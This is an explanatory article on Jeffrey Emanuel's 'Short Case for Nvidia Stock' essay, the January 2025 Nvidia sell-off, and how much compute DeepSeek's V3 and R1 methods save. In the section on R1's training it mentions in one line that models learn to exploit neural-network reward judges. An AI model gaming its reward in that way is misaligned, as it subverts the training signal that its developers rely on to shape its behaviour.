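# Jeffrey Emanuel on DeepSeek's efficiency and the demand for AI compute

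## Emanuel's argument that AI would need far less compute

In January 2025 Jeffrey Emanuel, a software developer and former hedge fund analyst, argued that the AI industry was buying far more computing power than it needed. He pointed to DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that had just released two AI models about as good as the best American ones, and that reported training one of them for a little over $5 million. If other companies copied its methods, he reasoned, they might need only a small fraction of the computing power that investors expected them to buy. Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, had the most to lose. Emanuel published the argument on his website in an essay called "The Short Case for Nvidia Stock". (Shorting a stock means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less.) Two days later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value,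 more than any American company had ever lost in a day.

Much of the essay is about other threats to Nvidia. The main ones are rival chips, including those that its largest customers were designing for themselves, and software that made it easier to switch away from Nvidia. The DeepSeek argument comes near the end.

### Emanuel and DeepSeek

Emanuel had worked for about ten years as an analyst at hedge funds, including Millennium and Balyasny. He studied mathematics at Reed College and left Wall Street in 2021 to start Pastel Network, a blockchain company, according to his interview with the financial news site MarketWatch, which SemiWiki reposted. By 2025 he was using AI models all day for programming. He presented this mix of experience as his qualification. He said that plenty of people knew the science better and plenty were better investors, but he doubted that many could match him at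 both.

DeepSeek had released its V3 model in late December 2024 and its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Emanuel ranked V3 with two American models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1 competed with OpenAI's o1. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. DeepSeek let anyone download V3 and R1 and published detailed technical reports on how it built them.

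Compute is the computing work that AI takes and, by extension, the hardware that does it. Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often only part of a word, and companies charge by the token. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and V3 has 671 billion of them. Engineers measure a training run in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one GPU (the kind of chip Nvidia sells) in use for one hour. Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock* shows that DeepSeek's famous cost figure of $5.6 million comes from 2.8 million GPU hours, on 2,048 chips over about two months, at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on lasting assets such as chips and data centers. Nvidia's revenue depended on the capex of a handful of very large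 companies.

### From one cheap model to a smaller industry

Emanuel started from the cost of training. He wrote that DeepSeek's V3 had cost "just over $5mm", while OpenAI and Anthropic were spending $100 million or more on a single model as early as 2024. He credited the difference to savings in how DeepSeek stored numbers, used memory and moved data between chips. People online estimated that these savings together made training about 45 times more efficient. Emanuel did not derive that figure himself, but he was "perfectly willing to believe" it was roughly right.

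Emanuel supported this claim with the prices of DeepSeek's API, the channel by which other companies' software sends requests to a model. DeepSeek charged about 95% less than OpenAI and Anthropic for comparable models. A company can undercut its rivals because it accepts a loss or because they take large margins. Emanuel doubted that the American labs were earning much on their APIs, and thought the gap could simply mean that DeepSeek needed nearly 50 times less compute. But his own round figures point to a gain of about 20 times, since a 95% discount leaves a twentieth of the price and $5 million is a twentieth of $100 million. The developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*, put o1's price at 27 times R1's, which is also well short of 45.

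Emanuel thought DeepSeek was probably telling the truth, because it had explained its methods and other labs would soon try them out. He knew that many people suspected the company of hiding chips it was not supposed to have.

Emanuel's argument applies to the whole industry because he expected every big lab to be taking DeepSeek's models apart and trying to build the same savings into its own training and inference. Meta, he wrote, was paying Nvidia billions of dollars for 100,000 H100 chips when DeepSeek had made a better model with about 2,000. He assumed that DeepSeek's chips were also H100s, but they were H800s, a version with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for sale in China under US export rules.

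Emanuel wrote that "naively" one should divide the total demand for compute by a large factor, if not 45 then "maybe by 25 or even 30?" He was less tentative in his summary, where he wrote that DeepSeek had matched other models at about 1/45th of the compute cost, and that this suggested "the entire industry has been massively over-provisioning compute resources".

The division is only valid if the amount of AI work stays the same as its cost falls. In that case, methods that are 25 times as efficient need one twenty-fifth of the compute. But cheaper AI may lead to new uses, and enough of them would increase total compute use, an outcome known as the Jevons paradox. Emanuel did not use that name, though he had noticed a version of the problem.

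### What the share price needed

Emanuel wrote that an optimist could call the saving "a mere constant of proportionality" that exponential growth soon outweighs, and he granted that there was some truth in this. If demand grows by a factor *g* every year, dividing it by *k* sets it back by log *k* / log *g* years. Dividing demand by 25 therefore sets it back 4.6 years if it doubles every year, or 1.4 years if it grows tenfold every year.

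A delay of four or five years matters little to someone who thinks in decades, but it matters to a shareholder who has already paid for the next few years of growth. Emanuel strongly believed in AI and expected it to change nearly every part of the economy within five to ten years. He wrote that if reasoning models and large numbers of humanoid robots came to need enormous amounts of inference, growth might be so steep that Nvidia would still do well.

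Emanuel estimated that Nvidia's shares were priced at about 20 times the company's expected sales for 2025. Its gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of making its products, was about 75%, so buyers were paying about 27 times a year's gross profit, before research spending and taxes. Only several years of very fast growth would justify that price. Emanuel asked what would happen if sales grew by 85% instead of more than 100%, and if the gross margin fell from 75% to 70%, still an extraordinary margin for a chip company.

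Because growth compounds, both changes together can cut profit substantially within a few years. If a company with sales of $100 doubles them every year at a 75% gross margin, its gross profit in the third year is $600. If sales grow by 85% a year at a 70% margin, it is $443, or 26% less. Investors who see growth slowing will usually also pay less for each dollar of profit, so the share price can fall further than profits do. In his interview on SemiWiki, Emanuel said that a company that will earn outsized returns for only a couple of years does not deserve a price of 30 times its earnings.

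A commenter on Hacker News, a programmers' forum where readers discussed the essay under the milder title *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia* (2025), made a similar calculation. If the AI market grows tenfold while each job needs half as much work from GPUs, demand for GPU work still rises fivefold. But a share price based on 40% annual growth for ten years requires a rise of about 28-fold. On those numbers, Nvidia would be overpriced even though the world would be using much more compute.

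Emanuel's essay conflates two claims here. The first is that demand for compute would fall short of what investors expected, which is all his case against the stock required. The second, much bolder claim is that the industry already had far more compute than it needed, which is what "over-provisioning" means and what dividing by 25 implies. Most of the argument that followed was about the second claim.

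### Reasoning models on both sides of the argument

The bolder claim is also hard to reconcile with the opening of the essay, where Emanuel set out the case in Nvidia's favor. He explained that for years labs had improved their models, with predictable gains, by training them with more parameters, data and compute. But he thought they were running short of good text. Leading models were training on nearly 15 trillion tokens. He estimated that the books Google had digitized, together with academic papers and old newspapers, might come to 7 trillion, and the labs had already used much of that. This shortage was a reason to expect slower growth in training compute regardless of DeepSeek.

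But reasoning models had created another use for compute, at inference. The more tokens such a model writes while working on a problem, the better its answer tends to be, a relationship Emanuel called a new scaling law, independent of the old one. In his own use, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o usually began replying to a long prompt in under ten seconds, while o1-pro, the version of o1 in OpenAI's $200-a-month subscription, could take more than five minutes on the same prompt. OpenAI had in some cases used over $3,000 worth of compute on a single task with o3, which it had not yet released. An ordinary model would rarely have used more than a couple of dollars' worth.

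Then, in his summary, he listed "more efficient inference architectures through chain-of-thought models" among the reasons total demand for compute could fall well below projections. The two passages are hard to reconcile, because by his own figures a chain of thought makes each answer more expensive. The increase from $2 to $3,000 is 1,500-fold, more than thirty times as large as a 45-fold saving. The o3 runs were an extreme case, but a 25-fold saving disappears once a model writes 25 times as many tokens per answer.

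R1 was far cheaper to use than o1, and DeepSeek had passed some of its reasoning ability on to much smaller models. Emanuel reported that one with 14 billion parameters beat many models several times its size. A customer who switched from o1 to one of these models would need less compute for the same problem, but the saving would come from DeepSeek's efficiency or the model's smaller size, and the chain of thought would still add to the compute used. Emanuel also pointed out that inference can run on a handful of chips, while training has to link thousands, so Nvidia's superior technology for linking chips matters less as inference grows. This is a good reason to expect Nvidia to lose business to rivals, but it has no bearing on how much compute the world will use.

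Nvidia used this point in its response to DeepSeek, which MarketWatch quoted in the article on SemiWiki. The company praised R1 as an example of using extra computing when answering, and added that inference "requires significant numbers of Nvidia GPUs". Emanuel's early pages support Nvidia here with examples and reasoning, while the line in his summary has no argument of its own.

### The essay's spread and the fall of 27 January

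Emanuel finished the essay early on Saturday 25 January. He told MarketWatch that 35 people were reading it later that morning, and about 1,500 at any one time by night. The investors Chamath Palihapitiya and Naval Ravikant shared it with their 1.8 million and 2.6 million followers on X. Morgan Brown, a vice president at Dropbox, pointed to it in a thread that drew more than 13 million views. At one point the traffic crashed Emanuel's website.

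Nvidia's shares opened about 12.5% down on Monday 27 January and closed 17% down, a loss of close to $600 billion in market value, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Investment writers quickly linked the fall to the essay. The Felder Report, an investors' newsletter, told readers who wanted to understand the rout to "look no further", and quoted the line about over-provisioning. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine called the essay a candidate for the most impactful short research report ever. The Economist's *Nvidia is in danger of losing its monopoly-like margins* called it "prescient", but blamed DeepSeek for the fall and noted that the shares rose more than 8% the next day.

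Nobody can measure how much of the fall Emanuel caused, because too much news reached investors at once. Over the same weekend, more than a million people downloaded DeepSeek's app, which overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app on the iPhone. The newsletter Understanding AI doubted that DeepSeek caused the fall, since R1 had been public for a week before the market moved. It suggested, while admitting it could not prove this, that traders had already heard about President Trump's plan for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, which he announced later that Monday. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, fell 12% that day, and there was no second sell-off after the announcement. Emanuel's essay could help explain the week's delay, because it came out between R1's release and the fall, but the surge in downloads also happened in that period.

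Emanuel's own theory was that he had persuaded some Nvidia employees to sell shares they had left untouched for years. His website's statistics showed more readers in San Jose, near Nvidia's headquarters, than in any other city, and he supposed that many of them worked for the company. MarketWatch found this plausible but hard to prove. The statistics did not record who employed the readers or whether they sold shares, and sales by Nvidia's staff would not by themselves explain why shares in TSMC and the rival chipmaker AMD fell on the same day.

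He spent the rest of that week giving interviews and advising hedge funds, eventually at $1,000 an hour. According to the hosts' summary of Bankless' podcast episode *DeepSeek R1 & The Short Case For Nvidia Stock* (28 January 2025), he attributed the fall partly to his essay and partly to DeepSeek, and saw an overvalued market and a move toward leaner models behind both. Three days later, Shaughnessy and Pondering Durian (2025) interviewed him for *Jeffrey Emanuel*, an episode of the Delphi Podcast, about DeepSeek's efficiency, competition in AI hardware and the effects of AI on work.

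Emanuel told MarketWatch that the banks recommending Nvidia "have absolutely no idea what they're talking about". MarketWatch found that 61 of 67 analysts rated the stock a buy and none a sell. Emanuel said that he had never held a short position in Nvidia himself, and called himself "the most bullish on AI". He also said that he was finally convinced, as he wrote, when he realized that every one of Nvidia's biggest customers was making its own chips, which threatens Nvidia's market share however much compute the world needs.

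## How DeepSeek's methods save compute, and how much

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to estimate how much compute each of DeepSeek's techniques saves. Emanuel's outline of them is mostly right, but he got several details wrong, and his mistakes tend to overstate DeepSeek's advantage.

### Mixture of experts

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and V3 has 61. In an ordinary or "dense" model, every token uses every parameter in every layer. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In all but the first three layers, DeepSeek divided most of the parameters among 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and added one shared expert that every token uses. Each layer scores the 256 experts for the token, sends the token to eight of them, and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those that scored higher. As a result, each token uses only 37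 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters.

Fewer active parameters mean less arithmetic. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, reports that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released in 2024, takes 2,448 billion. V3 therefore needs about a tenth of the arithmetic per token, by far the largest saving of any technique here.

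The experts sit on different GPUs, so if too many tokens go to the same few experts, some GPUs are overloaded while the rest wait. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number the model adds to the expert's score when choosing the top eight. After each training step, DeepSeek lowered the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raised the bias of underused ones by the same amount. The bias affects which experts receive a token, but not how much their outputs count.

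Emanuel singled out this balancing method as DeepSeek's innovation in mixture of experts, and it does seem to improve the model. In a test with 229 billion parameters, replacing the penalty with the bias raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 40.2 to 46.3, though MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.3 to 67.2. DeepSeek also tried a looser penalty that balanced the load over a whole batch of texts rather than within each text. On a small model, this worked exactly as well as the bias, so the looser requirement probably matters more than the bias itself.

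Emanuel's most serious technical error is his claim that only the active parameters have to be in the GPU's memory. It led him to think V3 could run on two Nvidia 4090s, gaming GPUs that together cost under $2,000. He wrote that the model routes each request to the experts best suited to it, and compared the experts to a committee with a lawyer, a computer scientist and a business strategist, though he warned that the analogy was loose.

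In fact, V3 chooses experts separately for every token in every layer. If the choices were random and evenly spread, a 100-token reply would use about 96% of the experts in each layer, so all 671 billion parameters have to be in memory. At one byte each, they need 671 GB. Two 4090s have 48 GB, and even a server with eight of the 80 GB chips that Meta used for Llama has only 640 GB. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory for AI inference, puts V3's memory needs at nearly twice those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, even though V3 uses a more compact number format.

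DeepSeek itself serves V3 on far more hardware than that. Its smallest unit for reading prompts has 32 GPUs, and its smallest unit for writing answers has 320, with one expert per GPU in each layer. Spreading the model so widely lets each expert work on tokens from many users at once, which is efficient for a busy service. DeepSeek conceded that units of this size could burden small teams.

A single user needs much less. Zhao and colleagues mention that software called KTransformers runs all of V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server costing about $10,000, with one consumer GPU. This works because the server's slower, cheaper ordinary memory can hold most of the experts. Emanuel was right that mixture of experts makes a very large model easier to run at home, but it does so by reducing arithmetic, and the model needs more memory than a dense model of similar ability.

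### Eight-bit numbers

V3's second large saving comes from FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits. Chips can process 8-bit numbers faster than longer ones, and the numbers take up less memory. The usual training format was BF16, which has 16 bits. Lockwood notes in *Llama 3.1* that Meta used BF16 for that model, and DeepSeek took it as the baseline for its own tests. Emanuel incorrectly wrote that most Western labs trained with 32-bit numbers, which would make the move to FP8 a fourfold reduction. Training runs do keep some numbers in 32 bits, but V3's training run did too.

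FP8 can at most double the speed of arithmetic relative to BF16. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 989 trillion in BF16. The real gain is smaller because FP8 is too imprecise for some calculations. DeepSeek kept higher precision for attention (in which the model relates each token to earlier ones), for scoring experts, and for the model's first and last stages.

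FP8 can represent only a narrow range of numbers. Before converting a group of numbers, the software scales them so that the largest just fits. If one number is a million times larger than the others, the others all round to zero. DeepSeek limited this error by scaling small groups separately. It used tiles of 1 by 128 for activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a token, and blocks of 128 by 128 for weights, which are parameters. An extreme activation can then reduce the precision of only the 127 others in its tile.

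DeepSeek also found that when an H800 adds up FP8 products, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the partial sum to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products.

To check whether FP8 harmed quality, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, in both FP8 and BF16. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, differed by less than 0.25% between the two formats. DeepSeek did not train a BF16 version of V3, which would have been expensive, but the tests are good evidence that FP8 reduces quality very little. According to Zhao and colleagues, no developer of a large open model had trained in FP8 before V3.

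### Memory, speed and communication

Multi-head latent attention saves memory at inference. To write each new token, a model refers back to all the earlier ones, so it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer instead of recalculating them. Uncompressed, V3's keys and values would take up 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek trained the model to compress them into 512, and stores another 64 that record the token's position. Over 61 layers this comes to 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. A 100,000-token conversation therefore takes about 7 GB instead of 52 GB, so the same GPUs can serve more people at once.

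Emanuel explained the compression well, but he was wrong that basically everyone else stored the full keys and values. Llama and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 already used a simpler method, in which several parts of the attention mechanism share one set of keys and values. Compared with Qwen2.5 72B, V3 reduces this storage by less than a factor of five. Emanuel also listed the compression among the reasons training was cheap, but storing keys and values is mainly a problem at inference.

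Multi-token prediction is mainly a training aid. DeepSeek added a small module that predicts the token after next, so each position in the text gives the model more to learn from. On a test model with 229 billion parameters, it raised the HumanEval score from 44.5 to 53.7, though the MMLU score again fell slightly. After training, DeepSeek can discard the module or use it to speed up output by having it guess an extra token, which the main model checks. The guess is right 85 to 90% of the time, and the model writes 1.8 times as fast. This is close to Emanuel's claim that the method "effectively doubles inference speed". But giving each user faster answers doesn't necessarily mean the service needs less compute. Zhao and colleagues report that the extra module slightly reduces throughput, the total rate at which the system can produce tokens.

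DualPipe reduces the time GPUs spend waiting for data. Because V3's experts are spread across many machines, moving tokens between them would take about as long as the calculations. DualPipe schedules two batches together so one can use the network while the other computes. If this eliminates all the waiting, training takes roughly half as long. DeepSeek also sends each token to at most four machines and reserves 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU for communication.

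Much of this delay, however, came from DeepSeek's design and the chips it had to use. A dense model doesn't have to send tokens to experts, and the H800's links within a machine run at 400 GB per second, compared with 900 for the H100. DualPipe mostly recovers time lost to a delay that was smaller for Meta, which trained a dense model on H100s.

Communication between chips also limits inference. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a system with one expert per GPU and ordinary network links could generate at most 67 tokens per second for each user. With Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs with fast links, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200 tokens per second. This weakens Emanuel's argument that Nvidia's linking technology would matter less as inference grew, because DeepSeek's most economical way of serving V3 uses hundreds of chips rather than a handful.

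### Testing the 45-fold figure

Emanuel introduced the figure of 45 as a gain in training efficiency, but on the page for his Bankless interview it became a claim that DeepSeek was "operating at only 1/45th the cost" of GPT-4.

Emanuel's dollar figures give a ratio of about 20. The true ratio could be higher, since he wrote that rivals spent $100 million or more, but a rival model would have to cost about $250 million for the ratio to reach 45. The comparison also assumes that the two sums cover the same things. DeepSeek's covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments, and Emanuel did not explain what the $100 million covered.

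GPU hours are a better measure because they do not depend on prices. Meta reported 39.3 million H100 hours for the three Llama 3.1 models, including 30.84 million for the 405B model. V3 took 2.788 million H800 hours, about one-eleventh as many as the 405B model.

Nearly all of this saving comes from mixture of experts. V3 needs 9.8 times less arithmetic per token than Llama, and it trained on slightly less text, 14.8 trillion tokens compared with 15.6 trillion. Together these give a factor of 10.3, leaving a factor of only about 1.1 for FP8, DualPipe and everything else. Those techniques presumably still made V3's training much shorter than it would have been without them, but much of what they gained went to making up for slower links and the extra communication that mixture of experts requires.

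Multiplying the best-case gains of 10x from mixture of experts, 2x from FP8 and 2x from DualPipe gives 40x, which is close to 45x. It is unknown whether anyone reached the 45x figure this way, but the GPU hours show that the combined gain is not simply the product of the separate gains.

The comparison with Llama is in some ways unfair to DeepSeek, because V3 was the better model on most of DeepSeek's tests, and just matching Llama would have taken less compute. V3's base version scored 61.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, where Llama scored 49.0, and 87.1 on MMLU, where Llama scored 84.4. However, V3's later training used answers generated by an internal version of R1, and the GPU hours do not include the compute used to make that model.

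Llama also took a lot of arithmetic to train for its level of performance. Qwen2.5 72B, another dense model, did slightly better than Llama on MMLU and MATH, though worse on factual questions. Training it took 394 billion operations per token over 18 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of Llama's arithmetic. V3 used about half as much arithmetic as Qwen and scored higher on most tests.

So V3 used about an eleventh as much compute as Llama and half as much as Qwen, without adjusting for V3's higher quality. Nobody can make the same calculation for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the models Emanuel had in mind, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published their GPU hours. A 45-fold saving is conceivable compared with some very wasteful model, but Emanuel had no good evidence for it.

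### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. It first ran an experiment called R1-Zero, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. The model received questions in mathematics, programming and logic, but no human examples of how to reason about them.

R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and DeepSeek used simple rules to reward them. A program compared math answers with the known solution and ran code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to judge the reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges. Retraining the judge would also have taken more compute.

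The training then scores each answer relative to the others in its group:

score = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes four answers, and only one is correct. The correct answer earns 1 and the others earn 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the first more likely and the others less likely. If two of the four are correct, they score only +1 each, because correct answers were more common. If all four are correct, or all four are wrong, there is no difference to learn from.

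The older method, PPO, uses a second model to estimate an answer's expected score, and this model is typically as large as the one in training. The group average serves the same purpose with almost no extra compute, so each training step takes less. Training still took 10,400 steps, over which R1-Zero generated more than five million answers, with a limit of 65,536 tokens each by the end. Its score on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew steadily longer.

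Emanuel described this experiment accurately, including the point at which the model began to stop and reconsider its work. But the released R1 relied more on people than R1-Zero had. DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and mixed English with Chinese. For general questions, where no rule can check the answer, DeepSeek did use neural networks to score helpfulness and safety.

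### Adoption by other labs

Emanuel predicted that other labs would soon confirm DeepSeek's results and copy its methods, and for R1 this happened within months. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, lists several models from outside DeepSeek trained with the same group scoring and rule-based rewards, including Skywork-OR1 (32 billion parameters) and Mini-R1 (3 billion). Some of these, including Skywork-OR1, started from small models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason like R1, so they are weaker evidence that the method works from scratch.

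Researchers also improved the method, and *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two of the variants. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, which had biased the training, so the correct answer in the example above would score +0.75. DAPO discards questions that the model never answers correctly. This avoids training on groups that provide no learning signal, but the model doesn't learn to solve the hardest problems.

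Large labs also took up V3's design. Meta had deliberately avoided mixture of experts in Llama 3.1, but adopted it for Llama 4 in April 2025. That July, the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K2, which follows V3 more closely by combining mixture of experts with latent attention. K2 has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

DeepSeek built partly on others' work. Mixture of experts was years old by 2024, and Nvidia's software already supported FP8 training. Nvidia had also announced that its next chips, the Blackwell series, would scale numbers in even smaller groups than DeepSeek did. Some labs would probably have moved in the same direction without V3.

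How much compute a lab could save by copying DeepSeek also depends on the methods it already used. Meta had a lot to gain because its models were dense. But Emanuel repeated a rumor that ChatGPT and Claude already used mixture of experts. If the rumor was true, OpenAI and Anthropic already had the largest of DeepSeek's savings, and copying the rest would have cut their compute by far less than a factor of 45.

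## What DeepSeek spent, and what its low prices show

DeepSeek's famous cost figure covers one training run, as DeepSeek made clear. Critics quoted much larger sums against it, some above $1 billion, but those are estimates for the whole company. The figures don't contradict each other, though Emanuel mixed them up in parts of his argument.

### One training run

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.788 million H800 GPU hours for training V3. The main training took 2.664 million hours, extending the length of text V3 can handle took 119,000, and turning the raw model into a useful assistant took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per GPU hour, which brings the total to $5.576 million. It said this figure excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data.

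Many people missed that warning. McKenna (2025), in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, attached the price to the wrong model, writing that DeepSeek said it had made R1 for under $6 million. The same article quotes Gavin Baker, an investor at Atreides Management, who argued that a lab can train such a model for $6 million only if it has already spent hundreds of millions on research and has much larger clusters of chips. In his *Written Testimony* to Congress, the policy analyst Gregory Allen likewise called it unfair to compare DeepSeek's $5 million with the hundreds of millions that American firms require.

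Some people doubted even the cost of the run itself. They suspected that DeepSeek had understated its GPU hours to conceal chips it was not supposed to have, which Emanuel considered possible but unlikely. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested the claim by working out how much arithmetic the training needed. A training run takes about six operations per active parameter for every token, so V3's main training needed roughly

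6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Epoch assumed that an H800 can do at most 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FP8 operations per second. At that speed, the reported 2.664 million hours were more than enough, since they allow about 14.4 × 10²⁴ operations and DeepSeek needed 23% of that. With the higher peak speed that Nvidia lists for the H100, the share falls to about 17%.

Epoch thought the puzzle was why the run had cost so much, and its answer was the traffic between experts on different GPUs. On pessimistic assumptions, just sending tokens to their experts would have taken more than 11 days of a 55-day run, and sending the results back and the later stages of each training step would have multiplied that. DualPipe hid much of this delay, but not all. Epoch also replied to people who thought V3 was too good to have been trained with so little compute. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice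 as much and was clearly worse, which Epoch attributed to DeepSeek's better methods.

The calculation can't rule out that DeepSeek lied about the amount of training text. Anyone can count V3's parameters because the model is public, but outsiders can't verify the number of tokens, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, noted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. If DeepSeek had trained on 30 trillion tokens instead of the 14.8 trillion it reported, the cost would have been about double. But 14.8 trillion is normal for a model of this kind, and Epoch found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported anything, so Emanuel was probably right to believe the figure.

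### The company's chips

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s but could not discuss them because of US export controls. Elon Musk replied "Obviously", and neither man offered evidence.

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis published a more careful estimate on 31 January. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, another version for China. They counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. That leaves some 30,000 H20s, but they described at least some as orders, so some may not have arrived. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created and funded it, and the two companies used them for trading and serving customers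 as well as research.

SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million. These estimates come from its own model of the chip supply, which it sells to subscribers, not from DeepSeek's accounts. There is firmer evidence that High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in 2021, before the US restricted exports. Patel and colleagues expressed most confidence in a lower figure, that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

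Even if the estimate of 50,000 chips is right, it doesn't show that V3's training cost more than DeepSeek reported. A fleet of that size could provide the 2.788 million GPU hours reported for V3 in about 56 hours. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would be about 4% of the fleet.

The estimate also allows a rough check of the $2 rent. It works out at $32,000 per GPU for servers, so the 2,048 chips would have cost about $65 million to buy, but DeepSeek could keep using them after V3. If the $944 million covers four years of operation and the chips are always in use, buying and running the whole fleet costs about $1.45 per GPU hour, which makes $2 a reasonable price.

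The company-wide figure matters more for Emanuel's contrast between Meta's 100,000 H100s and DeepSeek's 2,000 or so chips, because he compares Meta's fleet with the chips DeepSeek used for one training run. Meta's 100,000 chips could supply all the GPU hours for Llama 3.1 405B in about 13 days. If SemiAnalysis was right, DeepSeek's fleet was half the size of Meta's order, though many of its chips were weaker. That gap is much smaller than the elevenfold one between the two companies' training runs.

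Besides the final training run, companies need chips to test ideas, many of which fail, and to serve users. Patel and colleagues wrote that latent attention, DeepSeek's method of compressing keys and values, took a team several months to develop. A lab that copies the published method avoids much of that work, so DeepSeek's research, which its $5.576 million figure excludes, may have saved other companies compute. But they would still need chips for their own experiments, so it's a mistake to assume that their total demand would fall by the same factor as the compute for a final training run.

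In June 2026, The Monexus' *The $6 Million Lie* (2026) presented SemiAnalysis's numbers as the result of a forensic investigation. It repeated the January 2025 figures of 50,000 GPUs, $1.6 billion and $944 million, but described the $944 million as an annual expense. It cited a recent episode of the technology show TBPN, but TBPN Digest's *DeepSeek's real cost and the new AI reasoning paradigm explained* (2025) dates what appears to be the same discussion to 31 January 2025.

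### Whether V3 was unusually cheap

Amodei accepted the $6 million figure for the sake of argument but disputed what people compared it with. He disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two American models Emanuel had ranked alongside V3, had cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost four to nine times as much as V3. Emanuel had assumed $100 million or more.

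Amodei then estimated how much cheaper V3 should have been at the usual pace of progress. By his estimate, the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year, so a model as good as the American ones from a year earlier should cost about a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be somewhat worse than those models, by an amount equivalent to a factor of two in training cost. The trend therefore predicted that a model of V3's quality would cost about an eighth as much as the American models, and Amodei thought V3 was on that trend at best.

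This argument depends heavily on the fourfold rate, which Amodei called a guess. A paper his team published in 2020 found that better algorithms raised efficiency only about 1.68-fold a year, though it left out some other sources of savings. At that rate the expected gap would be about 3.4-fold, and V3 would be ahead of the trend. Amodei also had reasons to play V3 down, as he ran a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls. But Patel and colleagues also cited estimates of fourfold annual progress. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B further supports Amodei's view, because it came out a few months before V3 and took only about twice as much arithmetic.

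If Amodei was right, companies that planned their spending around steadily improving methods had already allowed for a model like V3, so its arrival would be no reason to cut those plans.

### R1's added training

The $5.576 million doesn't include the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek did not publish the cost of that step when it released R1. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek withheld the figure because it would reveal that the company had more GPUs than people believed.

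Epoch estimated the cost of the first round of reinforcement learning from the published method. It assumed 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions and 64 answers per question, and an average of 4,000 tokens per answer. That makes about 2 trillion tokens. At eight operations per active parameter per token, the round needed about 6 × 10²³ operations, which would cost $1 million if the chips ran as efficiently as they had for V3. Epoch kept $1 million as its estimate for all the added training, because a second round could have doubled the cost, but its guess at the number of questions could also have been double the true figure.

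DeepSeek gave its own figure in September 2025, in the version of its R1 paper published in Nature. The added training took 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same rent of $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, the final R1 took 41,000, and preparing training examples took 5,000. The total excludes V3 itself and earlier experiments with a smaller model on A100s. Adding V3's cost brings it to about $5.9 million.

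Epoch was right that the reinforcement learning step was cheap, but partly because two of its errors offset each other. R1-Zero generated about 5 million answers in training, roughly a hundredth of the number Epoch had assumed. But DeepSeek's chips also did far less arithmetic per hour than they had for V3. Using Epoch's figure for average answer length, they ran at about 1% of their peak speed. Even if the answers were several times as long, the share would be below 5%, a level that Epoch had considered unrealistically low. Reinforcement learning was therefore a small part of R1's cost, even though it used the hardware very inefficiently.

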